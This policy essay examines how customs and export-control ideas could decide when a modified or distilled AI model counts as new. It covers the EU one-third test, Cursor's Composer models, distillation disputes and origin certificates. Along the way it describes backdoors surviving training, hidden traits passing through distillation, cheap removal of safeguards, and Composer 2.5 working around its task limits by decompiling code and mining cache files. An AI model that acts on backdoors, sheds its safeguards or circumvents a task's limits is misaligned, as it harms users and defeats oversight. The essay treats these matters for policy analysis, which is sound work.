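Governments now trace inputs for ordinary tariffs too. Since July 30, 2026, American importers of certain copper wire and cable have had to report where the copper was smelted and cast, according to International Trade Insights' *Trade Law Update* (2026).

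### Export controls that follow the input

US export controls have two other ways to cover American inputs that foreign factories build into their products. The first is the de minimis threshold. For most destinations, a foreign product comes under US control if American parts that would need an export licence make up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few countries under heavy sanctions, such as Iran, the limit is 10 percent.

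Suppose a German company sells a machine for $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 20 percent of the price, so the company can sell the machine to Brazil without an American licence but not to Iran. For some especially sensitive items, the threshold is zero.

A safety regulator could do the reverse and treat a model as non-covered if too much of it came from a non-covered producer. If the regulator measured by price, Lab A's free weights would again count for nothing. If it measured by training compute, 72 percent of Firm C's model would count as coming from outside the regime. Firm C would have to add three times as much compute as Lab A and Firm B used together to cut that share to 25 percent.

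Dilution makes sense for controlled parts, since a machine with fewer of them gives its buyer less of the restricted technology, but it makes less sense for a hidden behaviour in a model. In the experiments that Chang and colleagues cite, planted backdoors survived further training, and no fixed amount of extra compute guarantees their removal.

The other device, the foreign direct product rule, can bring a product under US control because a foreign company made it with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the product contains no American parts. The United States used such a rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made for it with American tools.

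The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the idea to model weights. Weights trained in a data centre abroad could come under American controls if the data centre contained certain advanced chips subject to those controls. A note included weights that had since been fine-tuned or quantized, so modifying a controlled model would not have freed it from the controls.

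The rule would not have applied to the chain in the worked example. Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export* (2025) explains that the rule covered only the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted open weights. The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, days before enforcement was due to begin, so there is no record of how well it worked.

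A safety regime could still copy the structure of the foreign direct product rule by treating any model made from a non-covered model as non-covered, however much later work went into it. Because the rule doesn't require the finished product to contain the controlled input, such a regime could also apply to models trained on another model's outputs. But Firm C could then never make the model count as its own product, even by testing it thoroughly and correcting every fault it found.

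Customs law assigns a product a single origin, the last country where it was substantially transformed, because the importer has to pay one rate of duty. A safety regulator needs to know whether a danger from any earlier stage remains. Firm C could do enough work on the renamed model to substantially transform it under customs law, yet sell an app without repairing the safeguards that Firm B weakened. It could also restore those safeguards with a small amount of training, which a customs officer would probably treat as a minor operation.

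## Deciding when a modified model becomes a new model

Courts decide case by case whether work on an import amounts to a substantial transformation, but a company about to retrain somebody else's model needs to know before it starts whether the result will count as a new model. The one-third threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines is meant to make that possible.

### The one-third test

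The EU AI Act's preamble accepts that companies may fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act contains no test for when this happens. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier, a company that changes a model another party developed, as the provider of the changed model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because those are hard to measure, it adds an indicative criterion:

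training compute used for the modification ÷ training compute of the original model > 1/3

The threshold is a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. Running the same documents through a model with ten times as many weights takes roughly ten times as much compute, so companies could exceed a fixed threshold just by modifying a large model. The Commission also expects a change this big to involve a lot of new data and to alter the model's risks in ways the original developer could not have foreseen.

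If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces a third of that compute with a third of a legal threshold. The substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) otherwise. Both are normally lower than a third of the original's actual compute, because a model usually enters either category by exceeding its threshold. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure is therefore more likely to become a provider, which gives it a reason to ask for the figure.

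A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes, but it must appoint a representative if it is based outside the Union. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties.

Whether further training creates a new model can depend on who does it. When the original developer keeps training a model, or pays someone else to, the Commission regards the result as the same model, regardless of how much compute the training uses. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version makes this explicit. If Firm B were a contractor working for Lab A, its changes would be part of Lab A's model.

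The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the one-third threshold at first and left itself room to change the test as they used more compute. In April 2026, its page for model providers still relied on the July 2025 guidelines. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, reports that the AI Office is also preparing guidelines on "substantial modification" of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. This separate test applies to the system built around a model.

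### The test on the worked chain

One-third of Lab A's 4×10^25 FLOP is 1.33×10^25 FLOP. Firm B would have needed about 33 times as much training compute as it used to reach that threshold. Firm C used 40 percent of Lab A's compute, which exceeds the threshold, and its share would still be 39.6 percent if Firm B's training were counted as part of the model Firm C received.

Firm C may not know Lab A's figure, because Firm B renamed the model. If Firm C knows that the model poses systemic risk, it compares its own training compute with the substitute of 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which it exceeds almost fivefold. Oddly, if Firm B did not know Lab A's figure and had no reason to suspect systemic risk, it would count as a provider after all, because its 4×10^23 FLOP would be twelve times the lower substitute.

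### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with about a trillion weights. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on its own coding evaluations. Cursor first trained the model on a large body of data that was mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The tasks were coding problems that imitated real Cursor sessions.

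Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch announcement. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, then confirmed the base model and said it accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss", according to Dataconomy. In a post reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

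If b is the base model's share of total compute, the ratio in the Commission's test is (1 − b) ÷ b. With b at 0.25, Cursor's training used three times the compute of the original, or nine times the threshold. *Introducing Composer 2.5* acknowledges that Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85 percent of that model's compute to Cursor's additional training. If Moonshot supplied the remaining 15 percent, the modification used about 5.7 times the compute of the original.

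These are the company's own figures, and Robinson gave his in response to criticism, when a small share for the base model helped his case. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if Kimi accounted for more than three-quarters of the compute, so the figures would have to be very wrong to change the result.

The test depends on who changed the model and by how much, so Moonshot's permission does not affect it. The use of Fireworks' hosted platform could matter slightly more, because the Commission suggests that when a company fine-tunes a model on another company's servers, control over the weights may help decide which of them made the change. Cursor is the more likely of the two to be treated as having made the change, since it designed the training and sells the result only in its own product.

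So if Cursor supplies Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably the provider of a new model. The remaining counterargument is that the Commission does not count a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute went into it, and Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised for software engineering. This looks weak because a coding assistant that plans, searches the web and answers questions draws on much of what Kimi learned. If the argument succeeded, enough specialised training would remove a model from the rules for general-purpose models altogether, which would be a strange outcome.

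### Small changes with large effects

Bot Mutiny reported an estimate that stripping most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model cost $4,400. The chairmen's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes the expense as compute, so it can be converted roughly into FLOP. At an assumed $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second, $4,400 buys 2,200 hours, or about 8×10^21 FLOP. That is 0.02 percent of what Lab A used and about 1/1,700 of the one-third threshold for Lab A's model.

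The Commission is not bound by the compute threshold, because compute is only an indication of a significant change. It could decide that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes the model's systemic risk. Firm B's lawyer could respond that, under the same guidelines, a developer cannot avoid classification as a systemic-risk provider by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as present with or without them. The lawyer could then argue that removing safeguards does not change the risk.

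The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should deal with small modifications. It makes the modifier responsible for a large change partly because the original provider could not have foreseen the effect on systemic risk. The original provider should therefore presumably foresee smaller changes and allow for them in its own risk assessment. Anyone who releases open weights, for example, can expect people to remove the safeguards. This division of responsibility is reasonable when the original provider has duties under the regime, but Lab A has none, and nobody has made the risk assessment that the test depends on.

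Some changes use no training compute. CERRE's paper describes a provider that gives a chat system the ability to plan and use outside tools, letting it act with much more autonomy. The model's weights may not change. An employer can also change a recruiting tool's results by adjusting its scoring weights and lowering its shortlist cut-off through settings the vendor provides.

### Large changes that leave old risks in place

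Heavy training may not fix the problem that made a regulator care about a model's origin. Cursor used most of Composer 2's compute to make the model a better programmer. That training would not reliably remove a backdoor that an earlier developer had planted, or show whether the base model could help with a biological weapon. Moonshot's base model would need the same tests for both risks whether Cursor had added 3 percent to its compute or 300 percent.

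Such training is still relevant to safety, because a model that writes better code may also be better at attacking computer systems. Cursor's reinforcement learning also produced behaviour that only Cursor could see. In some practice tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct what was missing. Cursor says it found these workarounds with automated monitoring. They are harmless in a training exercise, but a model that looks for ways around a task's limits could do damage on a customer's network.

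This supports the Commission's view that large modifications create risks that the original developer cannot assess, but not the further idea that modifying a model removes its existing risks. Compute measures how much work went into a modification. A regulator also needs to know what the modifier changed and which of the original risks remain.

Reinforcement learning weakens another part of the Commission's reasoning, which treats compute as roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. A model trained this way generates much of its own training material by attempting tasks, so a company can use a lot of compute while adding little outside data. The resulting data summary may be short even though the model behaves very differently.

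### Changes that add up

A company that applies the test to each modification separately can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose eight firms in a row each add just under a third of the compute behind the model they receive. The total grows almost tenfold, from 4×10^25 to nearly 4×10^26 FLOP, and none of the eight becomes a provider. If each firm instead added just under a third of the compute behind Lab A's original model, the total would reach only about 1.5×10^26 FLOP, but still none of them would become a provider. The Commission compares a modification with "the original model", which could mean either the model a firm received or the first one in the chain.

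The obvious fix is a running total of all the training since the last firm that accepted the regime's duties for the model. This can change the result even in a short chain. If Firm C had added 1.3×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.6×10^25, it would be at 32.5 percent, just under the threshold, but Firm B's 1 percent would bring the total to 33.5 percent, which is over it. Firm C would then owe duties partly because of training that Firm B may not have disclosed, so a running total is only as accurate as the records passed on with the model.

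A single company can also change a model continuously. Cursor trains Composer on its interactions with real users and releases improved versions several times a day. Each update is presumably tiny, so testing releases one at a time would never find a significant change. This matters less for a provider already under the regime's duties, because the Commission requires it to keep assessing a systemic-risk model throughout its life. A modifier below the threshold would eventually come under those duties only if its changes were added up across releases.

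Measuring compute cannot capture every cumulative effect of modifications. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, where the first scores patients' risk before surgery and the others rely on that score directly or indirectly. The first vendor's update makes its model more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and the other three systems have not changed. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the system that warns nurses about deteriorating patients may perform worse.

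Merged models pose a harder problem for a test based on compute. Suppose a firm combines the weights of two models, each trained with 4×10^25 FLOP. Merging takes almost no training compute, so if the rule counts only the firm's own work, the modification used about 0 percent of the original's compute. If the rule treats one parent as the original and the other as the modification, the figure is 100 percent. The Commission mentions merging among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but the one-third formula needs a single original. A simpler rule for mergers would give the combined model the history of every parent. If any parent came from a non-covered producer and was large enough to trigger the regime's duties, the merged model would lack covered origin too.

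### Lower thresholds, fixed thresholds and tests

The Commission's April 2025 draft was much stricter. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, the draft would have made a modifier a provider once its changes used about 3×10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. At the $2 price assumed above, that much compute costs less than $2,000, compared with about $7.4 million to reach the final threshold on Lab A's model. Even the $4,400 spent on weakening Zhipu's safeguards would have exceeded the draft threshold.

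The draft also addressed changes that accumulate. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, a modifier could become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the combined compute for training and modifying it passed 10^25 FLOP, and its safety duties would not have been limited to the modification. The final section on modifiers drops this combined total, and its test depends on whether the original model already posed systemic risk. The Act still refers to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model, which a regulator could read as including the compute used to train the base model.

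The low threshold would have covered Firm B, but also a dentist's software supplier that spent $2,000 training a model to book appointments. A large company like DoorDash, with its 25 Chinese model families, might have had many such cases. When the Commission raised the threshold to one-third, it exempted these companies but gave up most of its chance of reaching firms like Firm B.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used fixed thresholds to decide who was responsible for a modified model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. If someone fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result became a new covered model and whoever fine-tuned it became its developer. Below that level, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer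 still had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm.

The worked chain is too small to be covered by SB 1047. If every firm used three times as much compute, as in the earlier comparison of state laws, and met the cost tests, Lab A would be responsible for its own model and for Firm B's version. Firm C would have used 4.8×10^25 operations and become a developer itself, although the state laws that have since passed would not cover it. Advocates of open models objected that a lab cannot control what strangers do with weights it has published. That is true, but the lab can still decide what to publish.

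The bill's fixed threshold equaled 30 percent of the training compute of the smallest model it covered, close to the EU's fraction, but would have been only 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27 operations. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter as models grow. The abandoned American export rule had no such threshold and continued to apply to controlled weights after any modification.

A rule could also test the model's behaviour and treat a change as significant if the model had gained a dangerous ability or lost its safeguards. This would easily detect Firm B's work. With 400 harmful requests, an evaluator can measure a 95 percent refusal rate to within about two percentage points, so a fall to 6 percent or less, as in Zhipu's model, would be obvious. An ability test would also distinguish models that share a base, such as Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which scored 52.2 percent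 and 63.2 percent on the harder tasks in Cursor's own coding benchmark.

Tests of change need a reference point, though. CERRE points out that a high-risk system has one, because its provider had to assess it against a defined purpose before selling it. A general-purpose system usually has no such assessment. Lab A's model has none under the regime, and if Firm C sold an unmodified copy of it, Firm C would pass a test of change even though nobody had been required to check the model.

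| Test | Threshold | Firm B (4×10^23) | Firm C (1.6×10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original's compute known | 1.33×10^25 | Below | Above |
| EU substitute, systemic risk | 3.3×10^24 | Below | Above |
| EU substitute, no systemic risk | 3.3×10^22 | Above | Above |
| EU draft of April 2025 | About 3×10^21 | Above | Above |
| SB 1047, if the base model were covered | 3×10^25 | Below | Below |
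| Loss of safeguards | A clear fall in refusals | Changed | Depends on whether Firm C repairs them |

### Whether new duties replace the old ones or add to them

Crossing any of these thresholds can have one of two effects, depending on the rule. Under a replacement rule, as in customs law, a big enough change makes the modifier the producer, and the earlier producer's status no longer matters. Under an additive rule, the modifier takes on duties for what it did, the earlier producer keeps its own duties, and any duties the earlier producer never had remain a gap in the model's record.

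There is a reasonable case for replacement. The modifier has the finished model, earns the money from it and is often the only company in the chain that a regulator can reach. A buyer would deal with one responsible company instead of tracing the history of a dozen. Replacement would also let domestic companies build on foreign open models, as Cursor did, without being permanently held back by the origin of the model they started with. If a company has supplied three-quarters of a model's compute and tested the result thoroughly, it seems harsh to keep calling the model somebody else's.

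The worked chain is an argument against setting a replacement rule at one-third. Under that rule, Firm C's 40 percent would settle the question, and it would no longer matter that Lab A, which supplied 71 percent of the total, had no duties. The Commission chose one-third to decide when a company has done enough to owe duties of its own, not when it has done enough to cancel what another company failed to do.

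The choice of rule also reverses companies' incentives. They try to stay below the threshold under an additive rule but to exceed it under a replacement rule, where doing so turns a non-covered model into a covered one. If Firm C had added only 30 percent, it would need another 1.33×10^24 FLOP to reach the threshold. That training would cost about $740,000 at the assumed price and wouldn't have to improve the model. The main risk to watch for is therefore firms splitting work among themselves under an additive rule, and firms adding unnecessary training under a replacement rule.

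The EU's approach is mostly additive. A modifier supplements documentation that should already exist, and takes on the full safety duties only for systemic-risk models. Supplementing works poorly when there is no documentation to add to. A modifier can then owe more duties if the original lab openly excludes the EU than if it quietly ignores the Act. If Lab A's licence excludes the EU, the exclusion rule applies regardless of compute, so a small modifier cannot avoid it by staying below the one-third threshold. If Lab A has no such clause and ignores the Act, it remains the provider in law. If Firm C then added 20 percent, it would owe no duties as a model provider, and the only company that did would be abroad and uncooperative.

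A better rule would make the threshold depend on the original model. If a covered producer has already assessed that model, a high threshold such as one-third makes sense because that assessment covers small changes, and modifiers could be asked only to check that they have not weakened the safeguards. If nobody had a duty to assess the original, the first company to sell it in the covered market should have to test the finished model, even if that company changed nothing.

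Additive duties burden small modifiers most. If a full evaluation cost $50,000, the dentist's software supplier would pay 25 times what it spent on fine-tuning, and a thousand suppliers using the same base model would pay $50 million to answer much the same questions. One thorough evaluation of the shared base, followed by a short refusal test on each version, would cost far less. Any of the suppliers or a trade body could commission the base evaluation without involving the lab that published the weights. Small firms could then afford to comply, provided they can show that their base model is the one that was tested.

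A regulator could reasonably accept thorough tests and repairs by Firm C in place of tests Lab A never ran, but not in place of duties about Lab A's conduct during training, such as protecting staff who report dangers. For those duties to have any effect, the rules must still consider how Lab A trained the model, no matter how much compute later firms use to modify it.

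## Models trained on another model's outputs

A company can train its model on the outputs of another company's model without using that model's weights. Suppose Firm C, instead of retraining the renamed model, had trained a new one from random weights, partly on text that Firm B's model wrote. The one-third test would have no original to compare the new model with, because it would not be derived from anyone else's weights. It would have covered origin under the wording suggested earlier, because the only firm that trained its weights was subject to the regime's duties. Yet it could have acquired many of its abilities, and perhaps some unwanted behaviors, from a model that nobody had to test.

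### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and everything else 3 percent. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised distillation in 2015 as a way of training a student model to reproduce such probabilities. At each step, training lowers this quantity, summed over all the possible answers:

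loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

Ordinary text would give the student only the next word, Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Perth, so the student learns more from each example.

Anyone can get the full probabilities from an open-weight model like Lab A's by running it. Companies that sell hosted models usually return only text, so an outsider trains the student on written answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses "distillation" in this looser sense, for training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. It adds that labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

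Labs also use models to produce training material in ways that few people would call distillation. A model can write practice problems or rephrase web pages, and the lab mixes this synthetic data with human writing. A model can also label existing documents, for example by scoring web pages so that the lab can train on the best ones. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the student's attempts, and the scores determine which behaviours training strengthens, even though the student may never train on text the reward model wrote. These categories can overlap with distillation. For example, a set of maths problems with a stronger model's worked solutions is both synthetic data and distillation in Anthropic's sense.

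### The accusations and the replies

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026), a joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through proxies that hide who is asking. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

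The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, which may explain part of the discrepancy but not the dates. The House Homeland Security Committee also concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, but its investigators drew on this advisory, so their finding does not independently confirm it.

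In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with over 13 million of them attributed to MiniMax. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It linked another campaign to Moonshot through request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that Google has documented similar attempts against Gemini, and that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

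By September, according to ThePrint, Anthropic had described operations by seven Chinese labs and said the largest operation was linked to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report behind that count, mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, which is consistent with what the agencies allege about Kimi K3. A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that those defenses had reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and outsiders can't check its account records.

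*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the advisory. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded, and the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also reports the commerce ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

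That last claim has some support. Chang and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed using Kimi K2.5 and that Nvidia documents using Qwen models to write training data.

How much a distillation clause adds to a safety regime depends on which model is the teacher. When Moonshot trains a model on Claude's answers, the model already lacks covered origin because Moonshot trained it outside the regime. A distillation clause would add little there, except where the training used too little compute to trigger the rules. When an American company trains a model on Qwen's answers, the model has covered origin, and a weight-based rule would treat it like any other covered model. If the teacher's origin should count, that case needs a separate clause.

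### What the student inherits

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related claim in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), though he was referring to guardrails meant to keep answers ideologically neutral.

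Many hosted services run filters outside the model, and a student model cannot acquire those filters by training on the service's outputs. It can learn the original model's refusals if the student's developer leaves them in the training data, but a developer that wants coding ability has an obvious reason to delete them.

Experiments on smaller models have had mixed results. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT wrote less toxic text than their base model. That same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues took a small version of Meta's Llama 2 that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned it on about 50,000 harmless instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. They first removed examples that concerned safety. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3 to 16 percent. Harmless answers written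 by people had much the same effect, so the increase seems to have come from the extra training and not from using the OpenAI model's answers.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when attacked with a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. Distillation may have contributed to the difference, but DeepSeek also decided how much safety training to do, and a comparison of finished models can't separate the two effects.

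A model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when those traits aren't visible in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before. They repeated the experiment with a model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code, this time also removing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on its numbers gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for copies trained on a normal model's numbers.

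The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If both start from the same weights, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, on any text, cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's and will usually move them closer. A student that shares a base with its teacher also shares weight ancestry with it, so a rule based on weights would already link the models in which this kind of hidden inheritance is most likely.

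Other traits can pass from teacher to student without a shared base. A student can learn a teacher's factual errors or political slant from the text itself, and deliberately built backdoors have survived distillation, as in the experiment Chang and colleagues cite. The agencies have also recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If companies do this, the resulting faults may reach customers of the distilled models.

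### Ignoring outputs, or counting only deliberate distillation

The easiest rule to apply ignores whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. The web now contains so much model-written text, mostly unlabeled, that a rule counting any amount of it would make almost every recent model a descendant of ChatGPT. A regime that tests every finished model would also lose little by ignoring whose outputs a model was trained on, since a test for dangerous abilities works however the model got them. A buyer worried about backdoors or bias would lose more, because knowing the source helps an evaluator decide where to look.

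A narrower option counts only deliberate distillation, which the rule would have to define. A drafter could borrow Chang and colleagues' definition, which includes formal distillation but not training on synthetic data alone. Read strictly, it would miss much of what the American agencies describe, where companies collect a model's written answers through ordinary accounts. It would cover a company that trained its model to match the probabilities of Lab A's open model. Both kinds of company could have copied the same abilities, but the rule would cover only the second, because it had access to the probabilities.

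New York considered broader wording in its RAISE Act. *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes the version the legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities.

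Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which does not mention distillation. The clause may therefore not be in the law that takes effect in January 2027. Arizona's proposed HB 4098 has the same criteria.

The clause addresses a weakness in compute thresholds, because a student can acquire abilities with far less compute than it took to develop them. The EU AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the student's total, but that adds very little. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active weight, so 200 billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active weights take about 4×10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of what Lab A used for training.

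New York's definition would have been easy to avoid, though. It doesn't cover a student model that is larger than its teacher, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, may well be larger than some of the models that Moonshot allegedly copied. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so a regulator might need their help to establish which model was larger. The word "supervised" also appears to exclude reward models.

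The US Senate's proposed defence bill is aimed at American products built on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a section, still a proposal in mid-October, that would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten Chinese companies and their "derivative models", including any substantially derived from them through distillation. The list includes Alibaba and Moonshot, so a strict reading of "substantially" might exclude Thinking Machines' Inkling and some Nemotron models that have no Chinese weights.

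### A threshold for training data

A drafter could set a percentage threshold for "substantially", much as American export law sets a de minimis share for controlled parts. Suppose a student model trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which 200 billion, or 2 percent, came from a restricted teacher. The student would be restricted under a 1 percent threshold. Under a 25 percent threshold it would not be, even if 2.4 trillion of the tokens had come from the teacher.

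The result also depends on what the rule counts. Assume that all 200 billion tokens went into the final training stage, where developers shape how a model reasons and answers, and that this stage used 400 billion tokens in total.

| How the rule counts | Teacher's share | 1 percent threshold | 25 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token once | 2 percent | Restricted | Clear |
| Teacher's text counted five times, because the lab trained on it five times | 9.3 percent | Restricted | Clear |
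| Final stage only | 50 percent | Restricted | Restricted |

If the teacher had graded 100 million of the student's attempts with one token each instead of writing text, its share would be 0.001 percent, and the student would pass on every line of the table. The lab could also get below the 1 percent threshold by dropping about half of the teacher's text, presumably the less useful half.

The share of training tokens that came from another model is a poor measure of that model's influence, because a few good examples late in training can have a large effect. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent. At 5,000 tokens an example, Gemini contributed 5 million tokens, while Alibaba had trained its Qwen models of that generation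 on up to 18 trillion. Qwen must already have learned most of the mathematics, so Gemini's examples don't account for all of the result, but judging by token count would attribute almost none of it to them.

The content of the text matters too. 许 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic found a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Summaries are shorter, so length may explain some of the difference. Even so, a measure based on share of tokens would count a page of detailed reasoning the same as a page of small talk.

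A 1 percent threshold might even clear the companies that the American agencies accuse. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February figures averaged 2,000 tokens, the three labs together collected 32 billion tokens, or 0.32 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The measurements are not good enough to show whether the agencies exaggerate when they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy or whether a small share can matter a great deal. 许 also reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, compared with the billions in the agencies' figures, though the trillions presumably include long prompts that users resend with each request and that never become training data.

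A better rule would drop the percentage and require developers to name any model whose outputs they deliberately trained on, and to say at what stage and for what purpose they used them. This would cover reward models and bought datasets, but not text picked up unknowingly from the web. The disclosure would guide testing without changing the model's origin. If Firm C trained a new model on text from Firm B's model, the new model would keep its covered origin. The evaluator, knowing that Firm B's model had weakened safeguards, would start by measuring how often the new model refuses harmful requests.

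## Certifying origin and certifying safety

A developer knows which models it trained on and how much compute it used, and a regulator usually doesn't. Running totals, coverage tests and disclosures of teacher models all depend on the developer supplying those facts in a form others can rely on. The usual way to get them is a certificate, a signed statement whose signer faces a penalty if it is false. A certificate for an AI model could cover its origin, its test results or the legal regime its developer was under, and a rule that requires the wrong one won't give the regulator the facts it needs.

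### Origin, tests and regime

An origin certificate lists the base models, teacher models, data and firms behind a model. Each firm can vouch only for its own work, so a complete certificate for Firm C's app would need a signature from every firm in the chain.

A test certificate records how a model performed on named tests and applies only to the exact weights the evaluator tested. If Lab A's model had refused 95 percent of harmful requests, that figure would not describe the renamed model, because Firm B weakened the safeguards afterwards.

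A regime certificate confirms that the developer was bound by a regulator's rules when it trained the model. The regulator has to issue it, because a developer's own opinion about which laws apply to it is weak evidence.

| Certificate | What it records | Who can sign it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Base models, teachers, data and firms | Each firm, for its own work | Whether the model is safe |
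| Test | Results of named tests on one exact set of weights | Whoever ran the tests | How the developer behaved, and any danger nobody tested for |
| Regime | Whose duties bound the developer, and from what date | The regulator | Whether the developer obeyed |

A model can easily have a certificate of origin, good test results, or a producer bound by safety duties without having the other two. Airbnb could produce a good origin certificate for its customised Qwen models, and an evaluator could give them excellent test results, but no American regulator could certify that its duties had applied to Alibaba.

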